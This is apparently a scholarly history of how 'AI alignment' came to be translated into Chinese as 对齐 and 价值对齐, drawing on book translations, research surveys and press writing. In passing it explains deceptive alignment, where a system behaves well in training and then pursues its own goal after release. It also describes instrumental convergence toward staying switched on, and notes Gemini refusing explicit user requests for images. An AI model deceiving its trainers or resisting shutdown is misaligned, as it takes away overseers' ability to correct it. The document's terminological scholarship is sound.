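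Seven English books that discuss the risks of AI could plausibly have brought the word into Chinese print, but Chinese wording from only two of them has been found. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang 2026), an article by two ethicists at Southeast University in Nanjing, quotes one sentence from 《人机对齐》 and paraphrases a passage from an older book.

| Year | Chinese edition | Translator and publisher | English original | Chinese wording found |
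|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 《超级智能》 (Chāojí zhìnéng, "Super intelligence") | Zhang Tiwei (张体伟) and Zhang Yuqing (张玉青); CITIC Press, Beijing | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 直接规定 (zhíjiē guīdìng, "direct stipulation") and 间接规定 (jiànjiē guīdìng, "indirect stipulation"), only in Sun and Wang's paraphrase |
| 2023 | 《人机对齐》 (Rénjī duìqí, "Human-machine lining-up") | Tang Lu (唐璐); Hunan Science and Technology Press, Changsha | Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | 对齐 in the title, and one sentence from page 10 that does not contain it |

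The table leaves out Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook and Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*, because no Chinese passage on alignment from any of them has turned up. The 2023 date is therefore provisional. Participants in an online discussion around 2022 listed Chinese translations of *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, so at least these three probably appeared in Chinese before 《人机对齐》.

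### Editions that could change the date

The Chinese edition of *Life 3.0*, 《生命3.0》 (Shēngmìng 3.0), would be a good place to look for a translation of "alignment", because Tegmark used the word to name a problem. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book, Tegmark (2017) argued that people will get their way as long as machines are fairly dumb, even if the machines cause a lot of trouble first. A superintelligence would get its way over people, since intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals. People therefore need to solve "the goal-alignment problem" before superintelligence arrives.

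The excerpt has the English word in three forms. "Aligning Goals" is part of the heading, "aligned with ours" describes a machine's goals, and "goal-alignment" names the problem. As with Russell's wording, 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent") would suit "aligned with ours" but not the heading or the name. Even if the translator chose 对齐, the term would probably be 目标对齐 (mùbiāo duìqí, "goal lining-up") rather than 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up"), since Tegmark was writing about goals.

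*Human Compatible* had the most influential Chinese supporters. According to a Concordia analyst's talk in February 2022, the Chinese edition was endorsed in 2021 by Huang Tiejun, a scientist who advises the government on AI, and Zhang Hongjiang, chairperson of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a large Chinese AI conference. The Chinese title, 《AI新生》 (AI xīnshēng, "AI new life"), does not mention alignment. If the text uses 对齐, prominent Chinese researchers had the word in a printed book about two years before Tang's translation. But the book's translator may have preferred a term based on 不一致 (bù yīzhì, "not consistent"), as in the subtitles of Russell's TED talk.

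Ord's book has a section called "Unaligned Artificial Intelligence", so the Chinese translator needed a word for "aligned" that could be made negative. A negative form of 一致 would have been as ambiguous as "consistent AI".

The textbook could be even more informative. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a reader's online note about the fourth English edition, Russell and Norvig discuss the alignment problem in their introductory material and in their own voice. In the 2009 edition they had mentioned existential risk mainly when reporting others' views. Students often learn a field's vocabulary from a textbook, and translators of textbooks into Chinese commonly give the English in brackets after a new term. If the Chinese edition does this for "alignment", one page would show both the Chinese word and the sense in which it was used.

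The Chinese edition of Harari's *Nexus*, 《智人之上》 (Zhìrén zhī shàng, "Above Homo sapiens"), came out too late to change the date of first use. A newspaper books page of 22 September 2024 presents it as the author's new work, at least eight months after Tang's translation came out. The book would be evidence only of how a general reader met the term after it was already in use.

### Superintelligence and later vocabulary

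Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in English in mid-2014, a few months before the terms "value alignment" and "aligned AI" began to catch on. He wrote about "the control problem" and "loading" values into a machine, so his Chinese translators in 2015 had less need for a fixed word for "alignment" than people translating books on the subject a few years later.

Sun and Wang describe two ways of giving an AI system human values, citing pages 263 to 265 of the Chinese edition. With 直接规定 ("direct stipulation"), programmers write the values into the system as explicit rules. With 间接规定 ("indirect stipulation"), the system works out people's norms by observing their behaviour and learning about their culture. Bostrom's English terms are "direct specification" and "indirect normativity". The Chinese terms share the noun 规定, so the methods look more alike than they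 do in English. Sun and Wang put neither term in quotation marks, so the wording may be theirs rather than the translators'.

The article presents both methods as Bostrom's solutions to a problem of 价值对齐. This does not show that the 2015 edition used that term, because Sun and Wang are evidently explaining an older book in the vocabulary of the 2020s. They also discuss systems that did not exist in 2015. Under the first method, they mention that Google's Gemini refused to generate pictures of white people even when users explicitly asked for them, which they attribute to oversimplified rules. Under the second, they mention GPT-4, which its developers trained using human feedback, and DeepSeek-R1.

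They do the same in a brief history of the idea, which runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 through Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 to 2014, when, they write, Russell first proposed the concept of 价值对齐. Russell was writing in English, so this is a Chinese name for his idea and not a record of Chinese usage in 2014, though someone searching for 价值对齐 next to an early date could easily mistake it for one. The article gives Wiener's warning in Chinese without using 对齐 or 一致. It says that the goal put into the machine should really be 我们希望达到的那个目标 (wǒmen xīwàng dádào de nàge mùbiāo, "the goal we hope to reach").

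### What the title 《人机对齐》 adds

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* (Christian, 2020) covers much more than future superintelligence. Publishers Weekly's review of the English edition gives the example of facial recognition that works far worse for people of one race or gender than another. Tang's Chinese title therefore applied 对齐 to a book about software already in use as well as machines that do not yet exist.

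A literal translation of the English title would have been 对齐问题 (duìqí wèntí, "lining-up problem"), which might have puzzled bookshop customers who knew 对齐 from word processors or office meetings. Adding 人机 (rénjī, "human-machine") makes it clear that the subject is people and machines. Chinese readers know 人机 from established expressions such as 人机交互 (rénjī jiāohù, "human-machine interaction"), a branch of computer science. The new title follows the same pattern, with the two parties first and what happens between them second, so 对齐 is easier to understand than on its own.

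The Chinese title also leaves out "problem". Christian's English title refers to something unsolved, while 人机对齐 could mean an aim, an activity or a finished result. The Chinese phrase is therefore easier to reuse, for example in the name of a course or research group, and writers can add 问题 (wèntí, "problem") when they mean the problem. The subtitle writers for Russell's talk had instead included the failure in the name.

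The title 人机对齐 does not indicate who has to adjust to whom. 人 ("person") comes first only because that is the usual order in compounds with 机 ("machine"). In a full sentence, a preposition can show the direction. Sun and Wang describe people adapting to AI as 人类向AI对齐 (rénlèi xiàng AI duìqí, "humans line up towards AI"), where 向 marks the side that sets the standard. The English word "alignment" does not indicate a direction either, but the English title does not place two parties side by side, so the question is less obvious.

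The two words in 价值对齐 don't specify who aligns with whom, but Sun and Wang use the term for machines aligning with people. This follows from their name for people taking on the values of machines, 逆向价值对齐 (nìxiàng jiàzhí duìqí, "reverse value lining-up"). Readers of 《人机对齐》 have to learn the direction from the book or from other writers.

The main title uses 对齐 without 价值 (jiàzhí, "value"). It is good evidence that 对齐 was in print as a name for AI alignment in 2023, but it is not an early use of the longer term 价值对齐.

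### The sentence on page 10

The one sentence found from Tang's text follows 如何确保 (rúhé quèbǎo, "how to ensure") with three things that 这些模型 (zhèxiē móxíng, "these models") should do:

- 捕捉到我们的规范和价值观 (bǔzhuō dào wǒmen de guīfàn hé jiàzhíguān, "capture our norms and values");
- 理解我们的意思或意图 (lǐjiě wǒmen de yìsi huò yìtú, "understand our meaning or intention");
- 以我们想要的方式行事 (yǐ wǒmen xiǎng yào de fāngshì xíngshì, "act in the way we want"), which the sentence describes as the most important.

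Publishers Weekly quotes the English for the first of these as "capture our norms and values", and the Chinese follows it closely. 捕捉 means to catch an animal or capture an image, 规范 means standards of conduct, and 价值观 means someone's outlook on what matters. Tang, like the early web translators, used 价值观 for "values". The established term 价值对齐 has the shorter 价值, which can also mean the worth or price of a thing. Some writers instead use 价值观对齐 (jiàzhíguān duìqí, "values-outlook lining-up"), which is more precise.

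The sentence doesn't contain 对齐, 一致 or 校准 (jiàozhǔn, "calibrate"). It describes alignment in ordinary words, so it doesn't show what Tang called it in the rest of the book. He very probably used 对齐, because it would be strange to put one word on the cover and another in the text, but a quotation from the text would be better evidence. The sentence also doesn't show how he translated Christian's technical terms, including the names of methods for learning people's goals from their behaviour.

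### How Sun and Wang use Christian's words

Sun and Wang introduce the quotation as Christian's summary of 价值对齐 (value alignment). Christian seems to have been stating a problem rather than defining a term, since "how to ensure" begins a question and "these models" refers back to models already under discussion. The problem in his title is alignment in general, so Sun and Wang slightly change the subject by using his account as a definition of value alignment.

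The difference affects what the term covers. Of the three requirements, only the first is about values. A voice assistant that mistakes a request to play a song for a request to buy it has misunderstood its user's intention, but it need not have the wrong values. If Christian's sentence defines 价值对齐, such misunderstandings count as failures of value alignment. English-speaking researchers more often put them under "AI alignment".

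Sun and Wang give two other explanations just before the quotation. They first call value alignment 以控制论作为基础的校准方式 (yǐ kòngzhìlùn zuòwéi jīchǔ de jiàozhǔn fāngshì, "a calibration method with cybernetics as its basis"), cybernetics being the study of control through feedback. The aim of alignment is for the operation and decisions of AI to 与人类的价值观保持一致 (yǔ rénlèi de jiàzhíguān bǎochí yīzhì, "keep consistent with human values"). Here they cite a 2024 article by Lin Aijun and Chang Yunfan. They then offer a blunter version of their own, 类人驯化 (lèirén xùnhuà, "human-like taming"). Christian is one authority among several, and his plain description compensates for the other two explanations being abstract.

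Sun and Wang did not adopt the book's title as a term. In their article, 人机对齐 occurs only in the reference list, in the entry for Christian's book. The same list has six Chinese articles with 价值对齐 in their titles, five from 2024 and one from 2025. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes moving from 价值对齐 to 价值共生 (jiàzhí gòngshēng, "value symbiosis"). Sun and Wang chose these references for an article on value alignment, so the list favours titles with that phrase. Still, if 《人机对齐》 had given Chinese ethicists their vocabulary, one would expect some of them to use its title, and these articles don't.

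The citation shows that Christian's sentence was circulating among Chinese scholars as an account of value alignment. Sun and Wang may not have learned the word from his book, since the definition they take from Lin and Chang already contains it. They may also have copied the sentence and its page number from another article. Finding out whether Christian's sentence became a standard definition would require searching for it in many articles and checking whether they share the same page number and errors.

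### Whether 对齐 replaced another word in books

The two books in the table do not show that 对齐 replaced 直接规定. They are different works with different translators, and the passage from the earlier one, as far as Sun and Wang report it, is about methods rather than alignment. Clear evidence of replacement would be a book whose first Chinese edition had 一致 and whose revised edition had 对齐 in the same sentence. Two books by the same translator, one from before the change and one from after, would be almost as good.

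Sun and Wang's definition suggests that 一致 remained in use alongside 对齐. In one sentence, they use 对齐 in the name, 校准 to classify the method and 一致 to describe the intended result. Their abstract likewise uses 价值对齐 as the term and 保持一致性 (bǎochí yīzhìxìng, "maintain consistency") for what it should achieve. A Chinese writer in 2026 could therefore still explain alignment much as translators had in 2017 and 2018, but now had a short name for it.

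There is also no sign that one publisher or translator was responsible for the word. 《超级智能》 came from CITIC Press in Beijing and 《人机对齐》 from a provincial science publisher in Changsha, and they share no translator. Only one book is confirmed to use 对齐, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. If the other books also use the word, the next step would be to compare their translators, series editors and technical reviewers, since a reviewer who checks terminology can influence several books without being named on the cover.

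### What a publication date can prove

Tang's translation came out in 2023, so someone had chosen 对齐 for the title by the end of that year. How much earlier is unknown, but the English book dates from 2020, and a work of more than 300 pages takes months to translate and then has to be edited and printed.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeared in November 2022, in the middle of this period. Tang could have settled on 对齐 in 2021 or 2022, when few people outside the field used it, or an editor could have changed the title in 2023 because the word had become familiar. The cover would be the same either way. In the first case, the book is evidence of an independent choice and may have helped popularise the word. In the second, the publisher was following a fashion.

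Other evidence could narrow this down. Publishers in China obtain a cataloguing record for a book before it goes to press, and its number, printed on the copyright page, includes a year. If the number for 《人机对齐》 begins with 2022, the title probably predates most of the attention that ChatGPT attracted. A dated translator's preface would also help, especially if Tang discussed the word. If the text regularly uses another rendering, such as 一致, then 对齐 in the title more likely came from the publisher than from Tang.

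Sun and Wang's reference to 《人机对齐》 ends in "2023, 10", where 10 is a page number, not the month of October. Other entries in the same list use this format. The entry for a translation of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* ends in "2012, 88", and the one for Bostrom's book ends in "2015, 263-265". The month in which 《人机对齐》 came out remains unknown, so it cannot yet be placed before or after Chinese newspaper articles from 2023.

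Journals are often more helpful than books for dating vocabulary, because books seldom give the date the publisher received the manuscript. Sun and Wang's article came out in May 2026, but according to its first page, the editors received it on 7 August 2025. Its wording could therefore predate publication by nine months, although revisions may have changed some words.

A publisher can correct a translation in a later printing without announcing a new edition, and an e-book may change without any printed record. Finding 对齐 in a 2024 copy of 《生命3.0》 or 《AI新生》 would therefore prove only that the word was used in 2024. Only a first printing that contains the word could move its earliest known date in a translated book to before 2023.

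## Chinese research papers on language models

The earliest dated use of 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up") found so far is in a figure caption from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Chinese computational linguists already used 对齐 (duìqí) for matching words between languages, and by August 2023 a survey written for them included a family of AI terms built on that word. The survey still defined the new term using the early translators' word, 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent"), as did most later definitions.

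### Song-Chun Zhu's group in July 2022

The caption belongs to a Chinese news item about an English paper, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from the idea that good teammates both listen and explain themselves. Its robot uses instructions and feedback to infer what its users want, and explains its own decisions to them. If it does either badly, the values of people and robots can become misaligned and the team performs worse.

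Yuan and colleagues worked at Peking University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and two University of California campuses. Chinese reports credited the paper to the team of its last author, Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯, Zhū Sōngchún), who is not the translator Xiaohu Zhu.

The journal Science Robotics published the paper on 14 July 2022. Three days later Du, Chu and Luo (2022), in *7 Papers & Radios*, summarised it for the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Jīqì zhī xīn, "Heart of the machine"). They described the work in three ways:

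- The headline has 让AI读懂人类价值观 (ràng AI dúdǒng rénlèi jiàzhíguān, "let AI read and understand human values").
- The summary has 实时理解人类价值观 (shíshí lǐjiě rénlèi jiàzhíguān, "understand human values in real time").
- The caption has 人机价值对齐过程总览 (rénjī jiàzhí duìqí guòchéng zǒnglǎn, "overview of the human-machine value lining-up process").

The headline and summary use "understanding" instead of "alignment". Understanding is a weaker idea, since a machine could understand people's values perfectly and ignore them. The technical term appears only under the picture, with no explanation and no English in brackets.

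English-language pages from China gave the term more prominence. Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (28 July 2022) used it in the headline, although the article also described robots that "read" human values. An English notice from Peking University describes machines that "understand human values in real-time", which matches the Chinese summary almost word for word. The article, the notice and the summary probably drew on the same publicity material.

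It is unclear whether Zhu's group itself chose the term 价值对齐. BIGAI's Chinese website lists the paper under its English title, and only the download and "read more" buttons are in Chinese. The journalists may have translated the caption themselves.

The news item survives only as a repost on another website, so its date needs other evidence. The item is presented as a digest of the week's papers, and another paper in it came out on 11 July 2022, which is consistent with the item's date. The caption could have been edited later, but there was little reason to do so. If the date is right, someone had put 人机 (rénjī, "human-machine") in front of 对齐 before Tang Lu's translation of Brian Christian's book appeared as 《人机对齐》 in 2023.

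Other Chinese researchers were writing about the same concerns in different words. The title of an article by Gu Tianlong (古天龙) and colleagues, in the first 2022 issue of a journal on intelligent systems, includes 符合伦理的 (fúhé lúnlǐ de, "conforming to ethics") and 价值敏感设计 (jiàzhí mǐngǎn shèjì, "value-sensitive design"). The title of another 2022 article, by Kong Xiangwei (孔祥维) and colleagues, includes 可信决策 (kěxìn juécè, "trustworthy decisions"), and neither title contains 对齐.

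Wang, Zhang and Zhu (2026) cite both articles in support of statements about 价值对齐 in *企业人工智能价值对齐* (Qǐyè réngōng zhìnéng jiàzhí duìqí, "Value lining-up of AI in companies"), a review in a management journal. Sun and Wang similarly applied the term to Bostrom's older book. A bibliography on value alignment can therefore include works older than the Chinese term.

### Xiong's survey of August 2023

Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University surveyed the field in *大语言模型对齐* (Dà yǔyán móxíng duìqí, "Large language model lining-up") (2023), for the China National Conference on Computational Linguistics, held in Harbin from 3 to 5 August. The survey gives the number of signatures on an open letter as of 6 July 2023, so Xiong was still working on the text less than a month before the conference. Its wording was final once the proceedings were published. No other Chinese text discussed so far can be dated so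 narrowly.

Xiong's argument for alignment research rests on two claims associated with Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have better goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Developers therefore have to work on a system's goals as well as its abilities.

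Xiong uses a pair of old Chinese words, 智 (zhì, "intelligence") for capability and 善 (shàn, "goodness") for value alignment, and says general AI needs 智善结合 (zhì shàn jiéhé, "intelligence and goodness combined"). The paper's English abstract has "capability and alignment" at this point, so 善 corresponds to "alignment". The pairing gives 对齐 a moral meaning that neither of its characters has. It also makes the term sound more settled than Xiong thinks it is. He goes on to ask whose values a system should adopt and how to keep small interest groups from hijacking the process.

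Xiong found that writers used several names interchangeably, and he had an objection to each:

| Name | What it leaves unclear, according to Xiong |
|---|---|
| 对齐 (duìqí, "lining-up") | Outside the field, readers can confuse it with other kinds of alignment, such as matching two or more languages in machine translation. |
| 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up") | It names what is to be aligned, but not the field or the object of research. |
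| 人机对齐 (rénjī duìqí, "human-machine lining-up") | It names the two parties, but not the field, what is to be aligned, or which party adjusts to the other. |

He settled on AI对齐 and LLM对齐, with the English abbreviation in front. He lists 人机对齐 as an alternative used in Chinese discussions but gives no source, so he may have had Christian's book or another text in mind.

A year later at the same conference, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) titled a paper *对齐的理论、技术与评估* (Duìqí de lǐlùn, jìshù yǔ pínggū, "Theories, techniques and evaluation of lining-up"), using 对齐 alone where their English title has "AI Alignment". They evidently expected Chinese computational linguists to understand the word in its new sense, although one title can't show how many did.

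### From headings into sentences

The translators of 2017 and 2018 used 一致 for "aligned" in sentences about values, and the translated newsletter used 对齐 only in headings. Xiong uses 对齐 in sentences too. When he explains Stuart Russell's 2014 phrase about intelligence "provably aligned with human values", he leaves out "provably" and writes 与人类价值对齐的智能 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhí duìqí de zhìnéng, "intelligence lined up with human values"). He also uses 对齐 when he discusses systems that modify themselves or become smarter than people.

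对齐 also takes a direct object in his text. The object is the thing that has to change in 对齐大语言模型 (duìqí dà yǔyán móxíng, "line up large language models"), but it is the standard the machines have to match in 机器对齐人 (jīqì duìqí rén, "machines line up with people"). English writers distinguish the two uses with "align" and "align with". Chinese writers can do the same with a preposition, but often omit it.

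### Terms built on 对齐

Once 对齐 was a noun, researchers could form compounds with it. The dates below are for the earliest use found of each compound in the AI sense, and earlier uses of most of them could easily turn up.

| Term | Literal English | English term | Earliest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人机价值对齐 (rénjī jiàzhí duìqí) | human-machine value lining-up | human-robot value alignment | July 2022, Du and colleagues |
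| 不对齐 (bù duìqí) | not lined up | misalignment | August 2023, Xiong |
| 对齐税 (duìqí shuì) | lining-up tax | alignment tax | August 2023, Xiong |
| 外部对齐 (wàibù duìqí) | external lining-up | outer alignment | August 2023, Xiong |
| 内部对齐 (nèibù duìqí) | internal lining-up | inner alignment | August 2023, Xiong |
| 欺骗性对齐 (qīpiànxìng duìqí) | deceptive lining-up | deceptive alignment | August 2023, Xiong |
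| 前向对齐 (qiánxiàng duìqí) | forward lining-up | forward alignment | July 2024, Ji and colleagues |
| 后向对齐 (hòuxiàng duìqí) | backward lining-up | backward alignment | July 2024, Ji and colleagues |
| 意图对齐 (yìtú duìqí) | intention lining-up | intent alignment | no dated example found |

外部对齐 (outer alignment) concerns the objective that developers give a system in training. In its first round of training, a language model learns only to predict the next word, an objective that doesn't reward honesty or kindness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, is meant to correct this. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then train a reward function on people's preferences between answers and use it to adjust the model further. Xiong points out that preferences are only a substitute for values, because nobody can write values down as a formula.

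内部对齐 concerns whether the trained system pursues the objective it was given. Xiong borrows an analogy from the English-language literature. Evolution selects for organisms that reproduce successfully, but it produced humans, many of whom choose not to have children. He uses 不对齐 for this kind of mismatch between the goal of a training process and the goal of what it produces. In 欺骗性对齐, a system has learned that developers will modify it if it performs badly, so it behaves well during training and follows its own goal after release.

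Chinese writers could have used 不对齐 for "misaligned" and the older 未对齐 (wèi duìqí, "not lined up") for "unaligned". Wang and colleagues give "misalignment" in brackets after 不对齐. But Xiong also uses 未对齐 for a training objective that does not match human values, so he does not keep the two words strictly apart.

He introduces 对齐税 in brackets, after asking how to prevent alignment from damaging a system's abilities. He gives English equivalents for most of the other new terms in the paper, but not for this one. He may have thought the question explained it well enough, or his readers may already have known the term, in which case it is older than August 2023. The paper also mentions 超级对齐 (chāojí duìqí, "super lining-up"), the name of a new OpenAI project.

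Xiong discusses Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, under which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. English-speaking researchers call this intent alignment, but Xiong does not call it 意图对齐 or give it any other Chinese name. He quotes the definition in English and considers it too broad. Elsewhere he writes 与人类价值/意图对齐 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhí/yìtú duìqí, "line up with human values/intentions"), where the characters 意图对齐 appear as part of a longer phrase, not as a separate term. Three years later Wang and colleagues called a similar approach 目标—偏好对齐 (mùbiāo–piānhào duìqí, "goal–preference lining-up").

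Chinese sources do not always use 外部对齐 and 内部对齐 in the same sense. IBM's *什么是 LLM 对齐？* (Shénme shì LLM duìqí?, "What is LLM lining-up?"), an explainer that cites a paper from late 2025, uses 外部对齐 for correcting a model after its main training and 内部对齐 for choosing the training data so that the model needs less correction. IBM and Xiong both class reinforcement learning from human feedback as 外部对齐, IBM because it comes after the main training and Xiong because it changes the training objective.

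前向对齐 (forward alignment) and 后向对齐 (backward alignment) are even harder to work out from their parts. They are literal translations of the English terms and are no clearer. According to a table in Wang and colleagues' review, forward alignment covers training a system through feedback and preparing it for unfamiliar conditions, while backward alignment means making and enforcing rules for its development and use.

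### New term, old definition

Xiong defines AI对齐 as a system's outer and inner goals both being 与人类价值一致 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhí yīzhì, "consistent with human values"). In a passage on Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, he says that a machine's goal should 保持一致 (bǎochí yīzhì, "keep consistent") with the goal people expect it to achieve. He then adds 即 (jí, "that is") and restates the point using 对齐.

Ji and colleagues define 人工智能对齐 (réngōng zhìnéng duìqí, "AI lining-up") as aiming to make the behaviour of AI systems 与人类的意图和价值观相一致 (yǔ rénlèi de yìtú hé jiàzhíguān xiāng yīzhì, "mutually consistent with human intentions and values"). Apart from the added "intentions", the wording matches the tenth principle in the Chinese Asilomar text, which used 相一致 ("mutually consistent") to translate "align". By 2024, 对齐 had replaced 相一致 as the translation, and Ji and colleagues used 相一致 to define 对齐.

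Later texts mostly follow the same pattern, but not all of them do:

| Text | Term defined | Wording of the definition | Contains 一致? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong, August 2023 | AI对齐 | 与……一致 (yǔ … yīzhì, "consistent with") | yes |
| Ji and colleagues, July 2024 | 人工智能对齐 | 与……相一致 (yǔ … xiāng yīzhì, "mutually consistent with") | yes |
| Jin and Liu, 2025 | AI价值观对齐 | 按照……发展 (ànzhào … fāzhǎn, "develop according to") | no |
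| Sun and Wang, May 2026 | 价值对齐 | 与……保持一致 (yǔ … bǎochí yīzhì, "keep consistent with") | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | 人工智能价值对齐 | 与……相契合 (yǔ … xiāng qìhé, "fit together with") | no |
| IBM, late 2025 or after | LLM对齐 | 与……保持一致 (yǔ … bǎochí yīzhì, "keep consistent with") | yes |

The clearest exception is *由“心”及“智”* (Yóu "xīn" jí "zhì", "From 'mind' to 'intelligence'"), by two psychologists, Jin and Liu (2025). Citing Russell and Norvig's textbook, they define value alignment as guiding AI systems to develop according to goals, preferences or moral principles set by a person or group. Their definition describes what someone does to a system, while definitions with 一致 describe the desired result.

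Wang and colleagues give a very similar definition, citing Jin and Liu and an English-language article, but add that AI should 保持一致 with humanity's overall values and interests. The added clause, which brings back the word 一致, may come from the English article or be their own.

Wang and colleagues' own definition uses 相契合 instead, which is odd because they had just distinguished 对齐 from 契合. In a table comparing four concepts, they describe 契合 as compatibility between things and 对齐 as a continuing process of adjustment. But their definition needs a word other than 对齐 for the state that the process should reach. Most writers use 一致, and Wang and colleagues chose another near-synonym.

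The pattern probably exists mostly because a definition needs a different word from the term it defines. English writers have the same need. The English abstract of Sun and Wang's article describes the aim of value alignment as "consistency between AI systems and human values". The pattern therefore doesn't prove that Chinese researchers had read the early translations. It still held on 1 November 2026, when the philosopher Tian Haiping explained 价值对齐 with 保持一致 at a meeting that Guangming Online (2026) covered in *生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究* (Shēngchéngshì réngōng zhìnéng de jiàzhíguān duìqí yánjiū, "Research on the values-outlook lining-up of generative AI").

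Jin and Liu's term uses the longer 价值观 (jiàzhíguān, "values outlook") where most writers use 价值, and Wang and colleagues complain that such variation hinders a shared vocabulary. Liu's laboratory at Beijing Normal University may have briefly used another rival term, 校准 (jiàozhǔn, "calibrate"). The title of an English post on its website, *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”*, suggests a Chinese original with that word. But the post also uses "values alignment", so "calibration" may only be a translator's choice.

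### Telling the senses of 对齐 apart

Computer scientists still use 对齐 in its older senses. One is matching words in two languages. Another is 实体对齐 (shítǐ duìqí, "entity lining-up"), finding records in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. In 图文对齐 (túwén duìqí, "image-text lining-up"), a system learns which descriptions belong to which pictures. A paper on language models may well involve several of these.

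The sentence 我们提出一种多语言模型对齐方法 (wǒmen tíchū yì zhǒng duō yǔyán móxíng duìqí fāngfǎ, "we propose a multilingual-model lining-up method") is invented but typical. Grammatically, it could describe a way of making the model treat a sentence and its translation as equivalent, or a way of making the model refuse dangerous requests in every language it handles.

The next few words usually show which sense is meant. If the method uses 平行语料 (píngxíng yǔliào, "parallel texts"), texts paired with their translations, the sentence is probably about matching languages. If it uses 人类偏好 (rénlèi piānhào, "human preferences"), the sentence is probably about behaviour. The tests also help distinguish the two, since researchers count wrong matches when checking language matching and look for harmful answers when checking behaviour. A mention of human annotators doesn't help, because people also mark matching words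 by hand. Both senses apply when a paper uses translated examples to carry safe behaviour over from English into other languages.

Two languages can be aligned without either being the standard, but in AI alignment a system normally has to adapt to human values or intentions. A phrase such as 与人类价值 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhí, "with human values") is therefore a better clue than the word 模型 (móxíng, "model") that duiqi means AI alignment.

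Putting "AI" in front of 对齐 is less reliable. In September 2026 the finance columnist Wu Zhifeng (吴志峰) gave the name 人工智能对齐 to his thesis that investors, economic planners and industrial policy should all line up with the progress of AI (Wu 2026, *人工智能对齐*). Ji and colleagues use the same term, but in Wu's thesis AI is the standard and the economy has to adapt to it. Xiong had criticised 人机对齐 for leaving open who adjusts to whom, but AI对齐, the name he preferred, leaves that open too.

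### How many papers use the term

No yearly count of papers on 价值对齐 from a Chinese journal database has turned up. Wang and colleagues say only that Chinese research started late and has produced a certain number of studies. Their list of main references gives a rough idea of the chronology. Of its 23 Chinese works, 12 have both 对齐 and either 价值 or 价值观 in the title:

| Year | Titles with 价值对齐 | Titles with 价值观 and 对齐 |
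|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 1 | 1 |

The 2023 title is an article by Yi Xiaoyuan (矣晓沅) and Xie Xing (谢幸) on 道德价值观对齐 (dàodé jiàzhíguān duìqí, "moral values-outlook lining-up"), in the ninth issue of a computing journal. The list was selected for a review of AI in companies, which its journal received in April 2026, so the numbers don't measure growth. They are consistent with the term entering Chinese journal titles after ChatGPT.

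A proper database count would need at least two searches, because a search for 价值对齐 misses 价值观对齐, which has 观 between 价值 and 对齐. A search for 对齐 alone finds both terms, but it also returns papers on translation, databases and images. Even a search for 人工智能对齐 would return Wu's kind of alignment.

Xiong reports that the number of papers and articles on AI alignment rose from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400 in 2017. He takes the figures from an English-language study of alignment research by Kirchner and colleagues, so they measure the growth of the field rather than the use of a Chinese word.

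## Press and industry writing after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people in China began writing about language models. Anyone who explained how the chatbot worked needed a Chinese word for "align", OpenAI's term for what its training was supposed to do. One blogger left the word in English that winter. In 2024 two media scholars put 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up") in the title of a journal article and used it in their abstract without English or quotation marks. The change was uneven, and some writers kept using 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent") and probably 校准 (jiàozhǔn, "calibrate") alongside 对齐 (duìqí, "line up level with").

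Most of the evidence comes from blogs, tutorials, seminar slides and translated reports. Three specialist news outlets would be better sources: 机器之心 (Jīqì zhī xīn, "Heart of the machine"), 量子位 (Liàngzǐ wèi, "quantum bit") and 新智元 (Xīn zhìyuán, "new intelligence era"). 机器之心 ran the July 2022 caption, but no dated article from any of the three on ChatGPT or models from around that time has turned up. They may well have used 对齐 earlier than the writers discussed here.

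### Explaining InstructGPT

ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next word, and its answers could be untruthful or toxic. OpenAI credited its "alignment research" with making the new models better at following users' intentions.

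InstructGPT was aligned to what a user wants from an answer, whereas the Asilomar principles of 2017 referred to human values in general. Chinese writers could so explain InstructGPT without mentioning 价值 (jiàzhí, "value"), and some wrote about 用户意图 (yònghù yìtú, "user intentions") instead. ChatGPT gave them a reason to use 对齐 on its own.

The blog post *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读* (jiǎndú, "brief reading") is probably from December 2022, because it mentions that friends keep sending its author articles about ChatGPT, that InstructGPT is almost a year old and that other researchers have already built on it "this year". According to the post, OpenAI wanted to 让语言模型与用户意图更加align (ràng yǔyán móxíng yǔ yònghù yìtú gèngjiā align, "make language models more align with user intentions").

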